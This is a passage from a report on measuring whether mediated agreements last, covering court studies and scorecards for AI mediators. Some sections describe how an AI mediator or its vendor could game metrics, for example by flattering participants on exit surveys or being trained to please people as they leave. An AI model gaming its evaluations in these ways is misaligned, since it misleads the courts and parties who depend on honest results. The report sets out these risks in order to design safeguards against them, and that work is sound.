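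The researchers did not find that this harm lasted. Caucusing had no significant effect on cooperation seven months later or on hostile motions within the year. But caucuses took up only 2% of the time on average among the parents who answered the later survey, so the data could hardly have revealed a lasting effect in either direction.

Summaries of this research simplify its findings. Shack (2016), in *Maryland Research Offers Insight into What Works*, concludes that more caucusing leads to poorer outcomes overall, and describes the parents' hopelessness without mentioning the lack of a long-term effect. The Maryland Judiciary's two-page handout, *Effectiveness of Mediator Strategies in Custody Mediation*, also omits this. Shack writes that reflecting made settlement less likely in both kinds of court, but the researchers found this only in custody cases. She does caution that the observers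 did not examine what happened in the caucuses, so the problem may lie in how mediators used them.

Mediators who did more reflecting got fewer agreements, so a court that ranked its mediators by agreement rate would have ranked them lower. Yet reflecting was the only technique in the table that went with better cooperation months later. Parents whose mediators had used it more were more likely to say that they could talk about their concerns and work as a team.

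This result could be due to chance. The researchers ran 35 tests, comparing four groups of techniques and caucus time against seven long-term survey measures. At the usual 5% threshold, about two tests should come out significant by chance, and two did. Chance is a less likely explanation because both results concerned reflecting and pointed the same way. But the model behind one of them accounted for almost none of the differences between parents, so the finding needs repeating before a court acts on it.

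In the long run, parents who settled were no more likely to cooperate, and no less likely to file a hostile motion, than parents who did not settle. A small claims settlement may end the relationship as well as the case, but parents have to renegotiate whenever a child changes school or someone moves house. Whether they can still talk may therefore matter more than what they signed in the first month.

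Even improvements that people sincerely report after a session may shrink. Resolution Systems Institute summarises a family mediation study in which 72% of surveyed parents said their communication had improved. When researchers interviewed parents weeks later, 54% said so. The share reporting better skills for resolving conflict was 70% in the survey and 54% in the interviews. The interviews may have reached a different mix of parents, so the true decline could be smaller or larger.

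### The case that mediated agreements last

The best-known evidence for mediation comes from small claims courts in Maine. Craig McEwen and Richard Maiman reported in 1981 that defendants paid in full in about 71% of mediated settlements, compared with about 34% of cases that a judge decided. They argued that people feel more bound by a promise they have made than by an order. Charkoudian and colleagues note that payment was also higher when mediation failed and the case went back to a judge, which a promise can't explain because those defendants hadn't agreed to a settlement.

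Neil Vidmar, who studied a small claims court in Ontario, offered another explanation. Defendants who admit owing part of the money are more likely both to settle and to pay, so higher payment rates after mediation might reflect their honesty rather than the process. McEwen and Maiman reanalysed their data in reply and maintained that the type of process still made a difference. Mediated deals may also be easier to pay because they can set a smaller sum or monthly instalments.

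Later studies have not consistently found such a large gap. Charkoudian and colleagues cite compliance rates for mediated agreements ranging from 59% to 93%, and a 1995 study by Wissler in which compliance was only "marginally greater" after mediation than after a trial. Mediation probably improves compliance in small claims, but a court should not expect it to double the number of people who pay.

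A randomised trial of custody mediation in Virginia provides stronger evidence, because the families did not choose their own process. Robert Emery and colleagues randomly assigned 71 families heading for a custody hearing either to try mediation, which took only a few hours, or to continue through the courts. In *Child Custody Mediation and Litigation* (2001), they report that 12 years later, 28% of parents living apart from their children in the mediation group saw them at least weekly, compared with 9% in the litigation group. Weekly phone calls were also more common, at 52% compared with 14%.

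The extra contact did not increase conflict between the parents. Fathers who had mediated remained much more satisfied than fathers who had litigated, but mothers' satisfaction differed little between the two groups. The trial was small and tested one programme, so other courts may not see effects of this size. Still, it is hard to attribute these differences to the kinds of family that end up in mediation.

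Families in the mediation group also changed their children's living arrangements more often over the years. Emery and colleagues interpret most of the changes as a sign of flexibility and cooperation, which makes sense because an arrangement made for a four-year-old may not suit a teenager. An evaluator who defined durability as keeping to the original terms would have scored the changes as a failure. For people with a continuing relationship, a better measure of durability is whether they can change the agreement without another fight.

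Emery's Virginia trial compared mediation with litigation, while the Maryland custody study compared mediated cases with one another. Mediation could therefore help families even if signing an agreement at the end adds little.

### Peace agreements that outside pressure holds together

Mediators of wars and international crises have fewer ways to make an agreement last, because no court can order a government to keep it. Kyle Beardsley reports in *Agreement without Peace?* (2008) that mediation makes rivals in an international crisis more likely to reach an agreement and reduce tensions in the short run, but that the peace is more likely to break down later.

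Beardsley's explanation starts with the incentives mediators add. Suppose a powerful country promises two rivals aid if they sign an agreement and threatens sanctions if they don't. Both sign, because they prefer peace with aid to war with sanctions. Three years later, the aid has ended and the powerful country has turned to another crisis. The rivals are left with a deal that neither would have accepted without the outside incentives. They may also have learned less about each other's strength and resolve than they would have by bargaining alone, which makes it harder to renegotiate.

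The mediator's style also seems to affect whether agreements last. Beardsley and colleagues found in 2006 that mediators who used rewards and threats were the most successful at getting formal agreements, while those who mainly helped the sides communicate did most to make the reduction in tension last. Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen reported in 2005 that ceasefires were more likely to collapse when third parties had pressed the two sides to stop fighting.

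In 2006, Scott Gartner and Jacob Bercovitch objected that mediators tend to get the hardest conflicts, because rivals settle the easier ones themselves. Mediated settlements would then break down more often even if every mediator did a good job. Gartner and Bercovitch argued that mediation itself helps once researchers account for this. The disagreement resembles the one over small claims, except that here selection makes mediation look worse.

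Random assignment could settle the question, but nobody can randomly assign wars to mediators. The safest lesson for other disputes is to ask what led the parties to sign. If a tenant signed because the mediator kept her there until nine at night, she will still have her reasons for refusing once she goes home and that pressure ends.

### What carries over to AI that hears each person alone

Many AI mediators, including the Habermas Machine, collect each person's views separately, so the Maryland findings on caucusing may point to risks in using them.

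In the custody cases, time alone with the mediator improved parents' opinion of the mediator and lowered their confidence in each other. An AI that listens patiently to each person could have the same effect. Its users might rate it highly, accept its proposal and then be unable to handle the first problem the proposal didn't cover. Evaluators can check for this by asking people before and after the session whether they could resolve their next disagreement without help.

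In the District Court, people whose mediators offered more opinions and solutions were less satisfied months later, although they had seemed no less satisfied on the day of the mediation. An AI that drafts every option, as the Habermas Machine does, may cause the same delayed dissatisfaction.

The comparison between human caucuses and AI mediation fails in several ways. Maryland's mediators usually began with both sides in the room, so separating them could be a sign that the talks were going badly. Separation isn't such a sign when an AI works with each person separately from the start. Human caucuses are also private, while the Habermas Machine shows the whole group the same statements. A system that privately tells each party what the other will accept is much closer to a caucus.

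The amount of separation also differs. Caucuses averaged 8% of the time in the District Court cases and never took up more than 71%, so extending the trend to parties who spend the whole process apart would be guesswork. Strangers who discuss the voting age online for 15 minutes also don't need to raise a child together afterwards, so it matters little if they lose confidence in each other.

Researchers could test this directly by giving the same AI mediator to pairs of people with real disputes and randomly assigning each pair to a shared chat or two private ones. If the private chats produced as many agreements but more of those agreements had been broken three months later, the warning from Maryland would apply to AI as well.

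### Following up AI-mediated agreements

The leading experiments on AI mediators were not designed to measure whether agreements last. Participants in the Habermas Machine study had nothing to carry out, and the sellers in Hale and Gratch's study were disputing a fictional jersey sale, so they had no real refunds to make. Simulated disputants can't provide this evidence either, because they never have to carry out what they agree to, such as paying rent.

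Researchers can recontact people online after a short conversation with a language model and check whether its effect has lasted. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the researchers found no sign that the effect had faded two months later. The model was arguing for one side, not mediating, so the study provides little evidence about whether mediated agreements last.

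For a group statement, the simplest follow-up is to show people the text again after three months, without reminding them how they rated it, and ask whether they still endorse it. A fall in the ratings might mean people had been caught up in the moment, or that later events had changed their minds. Asking a comparison group the same question about a statement they had never discussed would help separate these two explanations. If the statement called for action, evaluators should also find out whether anyone acted.

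For a dispute, the follow-up should come after the agreement has had a chance to fail. If a buyer has to pay in six monthly instalments, a call after three months can check at most half of the payments. Evaluators should ask both sides the same questions, including in disputes that ended without agreement, since some of those people may have settled later or stopped fighting.

Missing answers can greatly change the result. The Maryland researchers offered $10 for a follow-up interview and still reached only 42% of the District Court participants. Suppose an evaluator reaches 42 of 100 people who settled, and 34 of those 42, or 81%, say the agreement is holding. The true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 34%, if every agreement among the other 58 failed, to 92%, if they all held. In Maryland, people who felt the mediator had listened were easier to reach, which would tend to make the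 measured rate too high.

Court records avoid this problem because they cover everyone, but a fair comparison needs many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in returns to court from 40% to 30%, an evaluator needs about 350 cases in each group. With surveys that reach 42% of people, the evaluator would have to start with more than 800 in each group. A court that uses an AI mediator for thousands of small claims could collect enough cases within a year, at little cost, if it linked each session to the case file from the start.

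While waiting for those results, evaluators can reuse the vagueness test, in which readers apply a text to decisions chosen in advance. This time the decisions should involve foreseeable problems, such as a late payment or a tenant who falls ill. The test can still identify a deal that will fail at the first late payment, though Pruitt's study is a reason not to rely on it too heavily.

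## Putting several measures together

An AI mediator can do well on any single measure and still leave people with vague or short-lived agreements, or ones they were pressured into. A scorecard combines measures that detect different failures. The easiest measures to start with are those that courts can already collect about human mediators.

### The basic court data

Welsh (2021), in *But Is It Good*, lists the "bare bones" data that every court should publish about mediation and similar processes:

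- the number of eligible cases
- the number that the court referred
- the number that went through the process
- the number or percentage that settled
- the parties' views on whether the process and outcome were fair, how much control they had over the outcome, and whether they trust the court

The four counts show whether a high settlement rate covers most eligible cases or only the few that reached a mediator.

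These data can't show whether mediation treats people justly. Welsh argues that the most damaging injustice occurs when some groups systematically get worse results because of who they are. To detect it, she asks courts to also collect the terms of each settlement (including dollar amounts), the demographics of the parties and mediators, and the number of cases that return to court because someone didn't comply. A court could then check whether Black tenants agree to pay more than white tenants in similar rent disputes.

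Her longer list also drops the question about control over the outcome and adds one about costs and benefits. Evaluators of AI mediators should keep the control question, because an AI often drafts every option the parties consider.

Welsh wants the same data for trials, rulings on motions and lawyers' negotiations. Otherwise, a court that finds tenants without lawyers doing badly in AI mediation can't tell whether they would do better in front of a judge. *Bringing Transparency and Accountability (with a Dash of Competition)* (Welsh, 2020) cites a comparison of in-person and online hearings for traffic offences. Black and younger people paid higher fines than other groups in person, but not online. Judges decided these cases, so the comparison doesn't cover mediation, but it shows that a gap between groups may depend on the process.

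### Few courts publish even the basics

Welsh's two surveys cover court reports from about 2016 to 2020, so some courts may publish more now.

| Court system | What it published |
|---|---|
| Federal courts in Northern and Central California | All of the basic data, including the parties' views |
| Federal court in Southern New York | Referrals and settlement rates, but not the parties' views |
| Florida state courts | Referrals, sessions and mediated settlements, but not the parties' views |
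| Illinois state courts | Detailed figures for arbitration |
| Maryland, Texas and California state courts | No regular figures on mediation |
| Georgia and Idaho state courts | No figures on civil cases at all |

The federal courts as a whole reported only that alternative dispute resolution had "affected" more than 32,300 civil cases in 2019, without explaining what "affected" meant. After Welsh asked about these figures, officials found an error in the previous year's number and raised it from 25,500 to 28,800.

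New York's state courts planned to measure more when they began sending civil cases to mediation or a similar process as a first step. By June 2020 they had decided to record the type of process, its dates and outcome, and whether litigants felt fairly treated, heard and understood. They also planned to ask about the parties' own solutions. It was less clear how much of this information they would publish.

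Finding old data takes a lot of work. Maryland's court administrators refused Welsh's request for mediation figures partly because it would have taken 81 hours of staff time. Illinois made reporting easier by giving every case eligible for arbitration a separate number on the day it was filed. A court that introduces an AI mediator could do the same, and also record which version of the software handled each case. For the other fields, it could use the National Center for State Courts' published data standards, which cover the type of process, whether the court ordered it, when it ended and what the result was.

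### What each measure adds

| Measure | What it detects | Cost | When it is available | How a mediator or vendor could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case counts | Easy cases and hidden dropouts | Very low if the court's software has the fields | At once | Narrow the definition of "eligible" |
| Exit survey | Pressure, and people who felt unheard | A few minutes per person | At once | Flatter people, or survey only those who settled |
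| Blind reading | Vague terms and pushy messages | About an hour of readers' time per case | Within weeks | Add names and dates that look specific but settle nothing |
| Court records | Returns to court | Low once linked to the mediation | After a year | Add terms that make going back to court difficult |
| Follow-up calls | Broken promises and regret | Staff time, and often a payment to the participant | After 3 to 12 months | Favour promises that are too easy to break the peace over |
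| Outcomes by type of party | Worse terms for some groups | High, because someone must record terms and demographics | After hundreds of cases | Turn away the people who tend to do badly |

The times and costs are rough estimates. Court records and follow-up calls work well together because each catches cases that the other misses.

Blind readers, who don't know which mediator handled a case or how it ended, can read a random sample instead of every case. If two readers each spend half an hour on each of 100 cases, they need 100 hours in total. A court with thousands of cases can manage that, but a small programme might read only 20 and use the results to spot possible problems rather than to score the mediation.

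Exit surveys are cheap, but their results are often near the top of the scale. In both Californian federal courts, about 95% of participants called the process fair. *Renovating the Multi-Door Courthouse* (Edwards, 2013) argues that people tend to give the answers they think researchers want, especially in pilot programmes run by enthusiasts.

His example is a Californian pilot of early neutral evaluation, in which a neutral expert assesses the case soon after it begins. More than 80% of attorneys said they would choose it for other cases, but nobody volunteered a case that the court hadn't assigned to it. The attorneys may still have meant what they said. Few people whose cases the court had assigned asked to leave, even when they had serious reservations, so many may simply have accepted whatever the court did by default. For the same reason, if a court enrols people with an AI mediator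 automatically, the number who use it is weak evidence of how much they like it.

Questions about particular events make it easier for people to report a problem. Someone who calls the process fair may still say that the mediator kept repeating an offer they had refused. Evaluators should also report how many people gave the most negative answers.

### Two mediators whose ranking reverses

The following invented example compares two mediators a year after each handled 100 cases.

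| | Mediator A | Mediator B |
|---|---|---|
| Ended in an impasse | 20 | 35 |
| Settled | 80 | 65 |
| Settled, but breached within a year | 32 (40% of settlements) | 13 (20% of settlements) |
| Settled and still holding | 48 | 52 |

A looks clearly better on the day of the session, but B leaves more agreements in place a year later. The ranking by cost also reverses. Edwards estimated that a session in Cobb County, Georgia, cost about $2,291, including court administration, the mediator and the lawyers. At that price, each settlement costs about $2,900 with A and $3,500 with B, but each agreement that still holds after a year costs about $4,800 with A and $4,400 with B.

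B's lead assumes that a broken agreement is worth no more than an impasse. But if a debtor pays four of six instalments and then stops, the creditor is still better off than after an impasse. Let a kept agreement be worth 1, an impasse 0 and a broken agreement *b*. A then scores 48 + 32*b* and B scores 52 + 13*b*, so A is ahead again if *b* is more than about 0.21. If a breach leaves people worse off than an impasse, B's lead grows. Evaluators should therefore record how much of each agreement people carried out, as well as whether anyone broke it.

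The two mediators may also have had different cases. Among the busiest mediators in Edwards's data, one settled 39% of cases and another settled 77%. Edwards used the type and complexity of each mediator's cases, among other factors, to predict how many should settle, and found that the choice of mediator still mattered. But the full statistical model correctly predicted only 55% of outcomes, compared with 45% from always predicting a full settlement, so important differences between the cases may have remained. A court testing two AI mediators can largely avoid this problem by assigning each new case to one of them at random.

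### How many cases a fair comparison needs

With only 100 cases each, luck could easily produce the difference between 48 and 52. If B's true rate really were four points higher, A would still come out ahead in about a quarter of such comparisons. A standard approximation gives the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold:

**Cases per mediator = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²**

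Here *p* is the average of the two rates and *d* is the difference between them. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded, where 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance. For rates of 48% and 52%, the answer is 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.04², or 2,500 cases per mediator.

| What the evaluator compares | The two rates | Number needed per mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements that still hold, out of all cases | 48% and 52% | 2,500 cases |
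| Participants who call the process fair | 95% and 97% | About 1,540 survey answers |
| Cases that settle | 80% and 65% | About 140 cases |
| Settlements breached within a year | 40% and 20% | About 85 settlements |

A court with 150 cases per mediator could therefore learn that A settles more cases and that more of A's settlements fail, but not which mediator produces more agreements that hold. It should publish the settlement and breach rates separately and avoid ranking the mediators on the combined figure. If it would take thousands of cases to tell the combined figures apart, a difference in pressure or cost may be a better reason to choose one mediator.

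Comparing amounts of money often takes fewer cases. Suppose tenants with lawyers agree to pay an average of 50% of the rent claimed, and tenants without lawyers 60%. If the standard deviation in each group is 30 percentage points, a court needs about 144 cases of each kind to detect the gap (16 × 30² ÷ 10²). The gap wouldn't prove that the mediator was biased, since tenants without lawyers may have weaker cases, but it would show the court where to check for bias. The court could then test for it directly by replaying a dispute with the parties' details swapped.

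### Cheaper early signs

Waiting a year for results is a particular problem with AI because the vendor may have replaced the model by then. Early signs can help a court decide whether to keep using a new version.

The rate of missed first payments is one candidate measure. If the first payment is missed in 25% of A's settlements and 10% of B's, a court needs only about 100 settlements per mediator to detect the difference, and can do so within weeks. But it should first check, using older cases, that people who miss the first payment are much more likely to break the agreement later. It should repeat the check once vendors know about the measure, because a system could improve its score by making every first payment $1.

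Simulated disputes give even faster results. Yun and colleagues measure consensus gain, how promptly a mediator responds when talks get worse, and how much each message helps.

**Timeliness = (1 − turns before the mediator responds ÷ 10) × 100**

The count of turns starts when the agreement score falls by at least 0.1 from one turn to the next. A mediator that responds three turns later scores 70, and one that does not respond within ten turns scores 0.

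**Effectiveness = rise in agreement ÷ gap that remained before the message × 100**

The rise is the increase in agreement from just before the mediator's message to five turns after it. If agreement goes from 0.40 to 0.55, the message closes 0.15 of the 0.60 gap to full agreement, or 25%, and scores 25.

Each measure is easy to game when reported alone. A mediator that speaks after every turn will score well on responding promptly to setbacks, and one that speaks only when the parties are about to agree will score well on effectiveness. Reporting both scores makes these tricks easier to spot. The scores can show that an update has made a mediator slow or clumsy before real people use it, but they can't predict whether parties will breach their agreements.

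### One total or several minimum standards

Combining the measures into a single score makes mediators easy to rank, but the ranking depends on how much weight each measure gets. Suppose 70% of A's participants and 95% of B's say they felt free to refuse a deal. The table combines those figures with the settlement rates, 80% for A and 65% for B.

| Weight on settlement and on freedom to refuse | A's total | B's total |
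|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 77 | 74 |
| 50% and 50% | 75 | 80 |

A total score also lets a mediator make up for pressuring people by settling more cases. Minimum standards prevent that. For example, a court could reject any mediator if more than 5% of participants wrongly believed they would be penalized for refusing, however many cases it settled.

Minimum standards have their own problems. If a mediator's true rate is 4%, a survey of 100 people will still put it above the 5% limit about one time in five. Minimum standards also give no incentive to improve a mediator that is safely within the limit. A sensible compromise is to use minimum standards for harms such as pressure or unequal treatment, then use settlements and breaches to compare the mediators that meet them. A result close to the limit should lead to a larger survey rather than an automatic ban.

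### Giving credit for a justified impasse

The figures for A and B don't show whether the cases that ended without agreement should have settled. To find out, a court could give two experienced lawyers the case file and the last offer, without naming the mediator, and ask them whether a well-informed party had good reason to refuse.

Suppose the lawyers find that 5 of A's 20 impasses and 20 of B's 35 were justified. Each mediator then has 15 cases that probably should have settled but didn't, so B's lower settlement rate looks much less like a failure. The lawyers should review a sample of settlements in the same way, because otherwise a mediator would get credit for good refusals but lose nothing when someone accepted a terrible offer.

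Later court judgments provide a check on the lawyers. If parties who refused an offer of around $10,000 won an average of $16,000 after costs, their refusals were probably reasonable as a group. One trial proves little, because a party can make a good decision and still lose. Judgments also cover only the cases that went to trial, and some of the others may have settled later.

The court should publish justified impasses separately instead of adding them to the settlements. A mediator who got the same credit for either result might stop trying whenever a case became difficult.

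### Keeping some measures out of training

A vendor will reasonably want to use exit surveys to improve its system. But if it trains on every measure in the scorecard, nobody will be able to tell independently whether the system has improved or has only learned to score well. The court could share survey results with the vendor but withhold the blind readings and the data on returns to court. If survey ratings rise after an update while the withheld measures stay flat or get worse, the vendor has probably trained the system to please people as they leave.

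Choosing between versions can weaken a private measure even without training. Suppose a vendor tests 20 equally good versions on 100 cases each, and all have a true success rate of 50%. The best result will average about 59% through luck alone. The court should therefore test the winning version on new cases and publish that result instead.

If the court keeps its evaluation secret, people can't challenge the standard it uses and vendors can't fix the problems it finds. The court can publish what it measures and how each system did, while keeping the specific test disputes and the individual readings private.

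### Who runs the follow-up and who sees the files

The vendor shouldn't run the follow-up, because it can gain from a good result. Edwards makes a similar point about human mediators in pilot programmes, who may get more work if the pilot looks successful. Court staff can check the records cheaply, but parties may hesitate to criticise a court's mediator to the court itself. A university or another outside group could make the calls and do the blind reading, under a contract that lets it publish poor results.

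Outside reviewers also create a confidentiality problem. In *What privacy leads must ask before allowing generative AI*, Kim (2026) warns that parties who put case files into unvetted AI tools may expose trade secrets or accidentally give up attorney-client privilege, the legal protection for what clients tell their lawyers. Sending the same files to an evaluator needs similar care, so reviewers should have the parties' consent, remove names where possible, and delete the transcripts afterward.

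Counting cases and payments doesn't require a transcript. Welsh proposes that courts collect settlement terms but publish only totals and averages. She notes that state rules requiring disclosure of medical malpractice settlements have not been shown to reduce settlement. Averages can still identify people when a group is small. If only one tenant in a county used an AI interpreter, that group's average payment is what she paid, so the court should combine small groups before publishing.

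### What current guidance asks for

Slaw's *AI and ADR Neutrals* (2026) reports that formal guidance on AI in dispute resolution is still limited. Slaw's *AI in Mediation: The Tool Is Not the Process* (2026) observes that much of the discussion concerns confidentiality, neutrality, disclosure and human judgement. These matter, but a confidential, properly disclosed tool can still produce agreements that fail.

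The Family Mediation Council's *Guidance on the use of AI in Family Mediation* (2026) tells British mediators to check AI output themselves, get clients' consent, and consider whether a tool could make them look biased. None of its nine points involves recording settlements, complaints or broken agreements. It also tells mediators to test new tools and to reconsider a tool after an update, and a scorecard would give them specific measures to use when they do.

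Other bodies take a similar approach. The Singapore Mediation Centre's *SMC Prompt Engineering Guide for Mediators* (2026) provides sample wording for mediators to tell the parties that AI output may contain errors and bias, and that the mediator assesses it independently. The International Bar Association's *Guidelines on the use of generative AI in mediation* (2025) suggests uses for mediators, parties and institutions, subject to safeguards. The American Arbitration Association (AAA-ICDR) has replaced its 2023 principles with new standards, which *The AAAi Standards for Use of AI in ADR* describes as guidance on ethical, effective and human-centred use.

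The closest thing to a list of criteria is a checklist from the National Center for Technology and Dispute Resolution and the International Council for Online Dispute Resolution. It lists access, fairness, legal compliance and data protection as things for practitioners to consider before they use a tool (UMass Amherst, 2026). An evaluator could measure access by who drops out before mediation, and fairness by the terms different groups get. Welsh's lists are more useful for designing a scorecard because they name the data to collect.

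### The case for keeping simple rates

Edwards defends settlement rates against critics who want courts to focus on broader aims. Settlement is a main purpose of court mediation, and parties, lawyers and mediators commonly treat it as the main goal. Edwards also argues that settlement and good communication support each other. The evidence is that sessions ending in full settlement lasted 3.23 hours on average, compared with 2.42 hours for those ending in an impasse. This is weak support, since people may leave early when a deal looks hopeless.

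Low cost and comparability are stronger arguments. Public figures that everyone can understand can also change behaviour. Edwards cites a federal law that required twice-yearly reports listing each judge's cases more than three years old. The number of such cases fell by about a quarter, though this doesn't show whether judges handled them well.

A simple rate also leaves evaluators less room to impose their own values. Whoever sets the weights for respect, clarity and durability partly decides what good mediation is. *Pressing Questions for the Use of AI in ADR* warns that AI could make mediation one-size-fits-all, with values that come from the technology field rather than dispute resolution. A vendor's scorecard could have that effect. Counting settlements also favours closing cases over the other aims, but readers can see what the number includes.

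These are good reasons to keep the settlement rate on the scorecard, alongside the number of eligible cases. A programme with 50 cases a year could add three exit questions about pressure and a yearly check of court records, and leave the other measures to larger courts. It would have too few cases to rank two similar mediators, but it could still notice if a third of its agreements returned to court.
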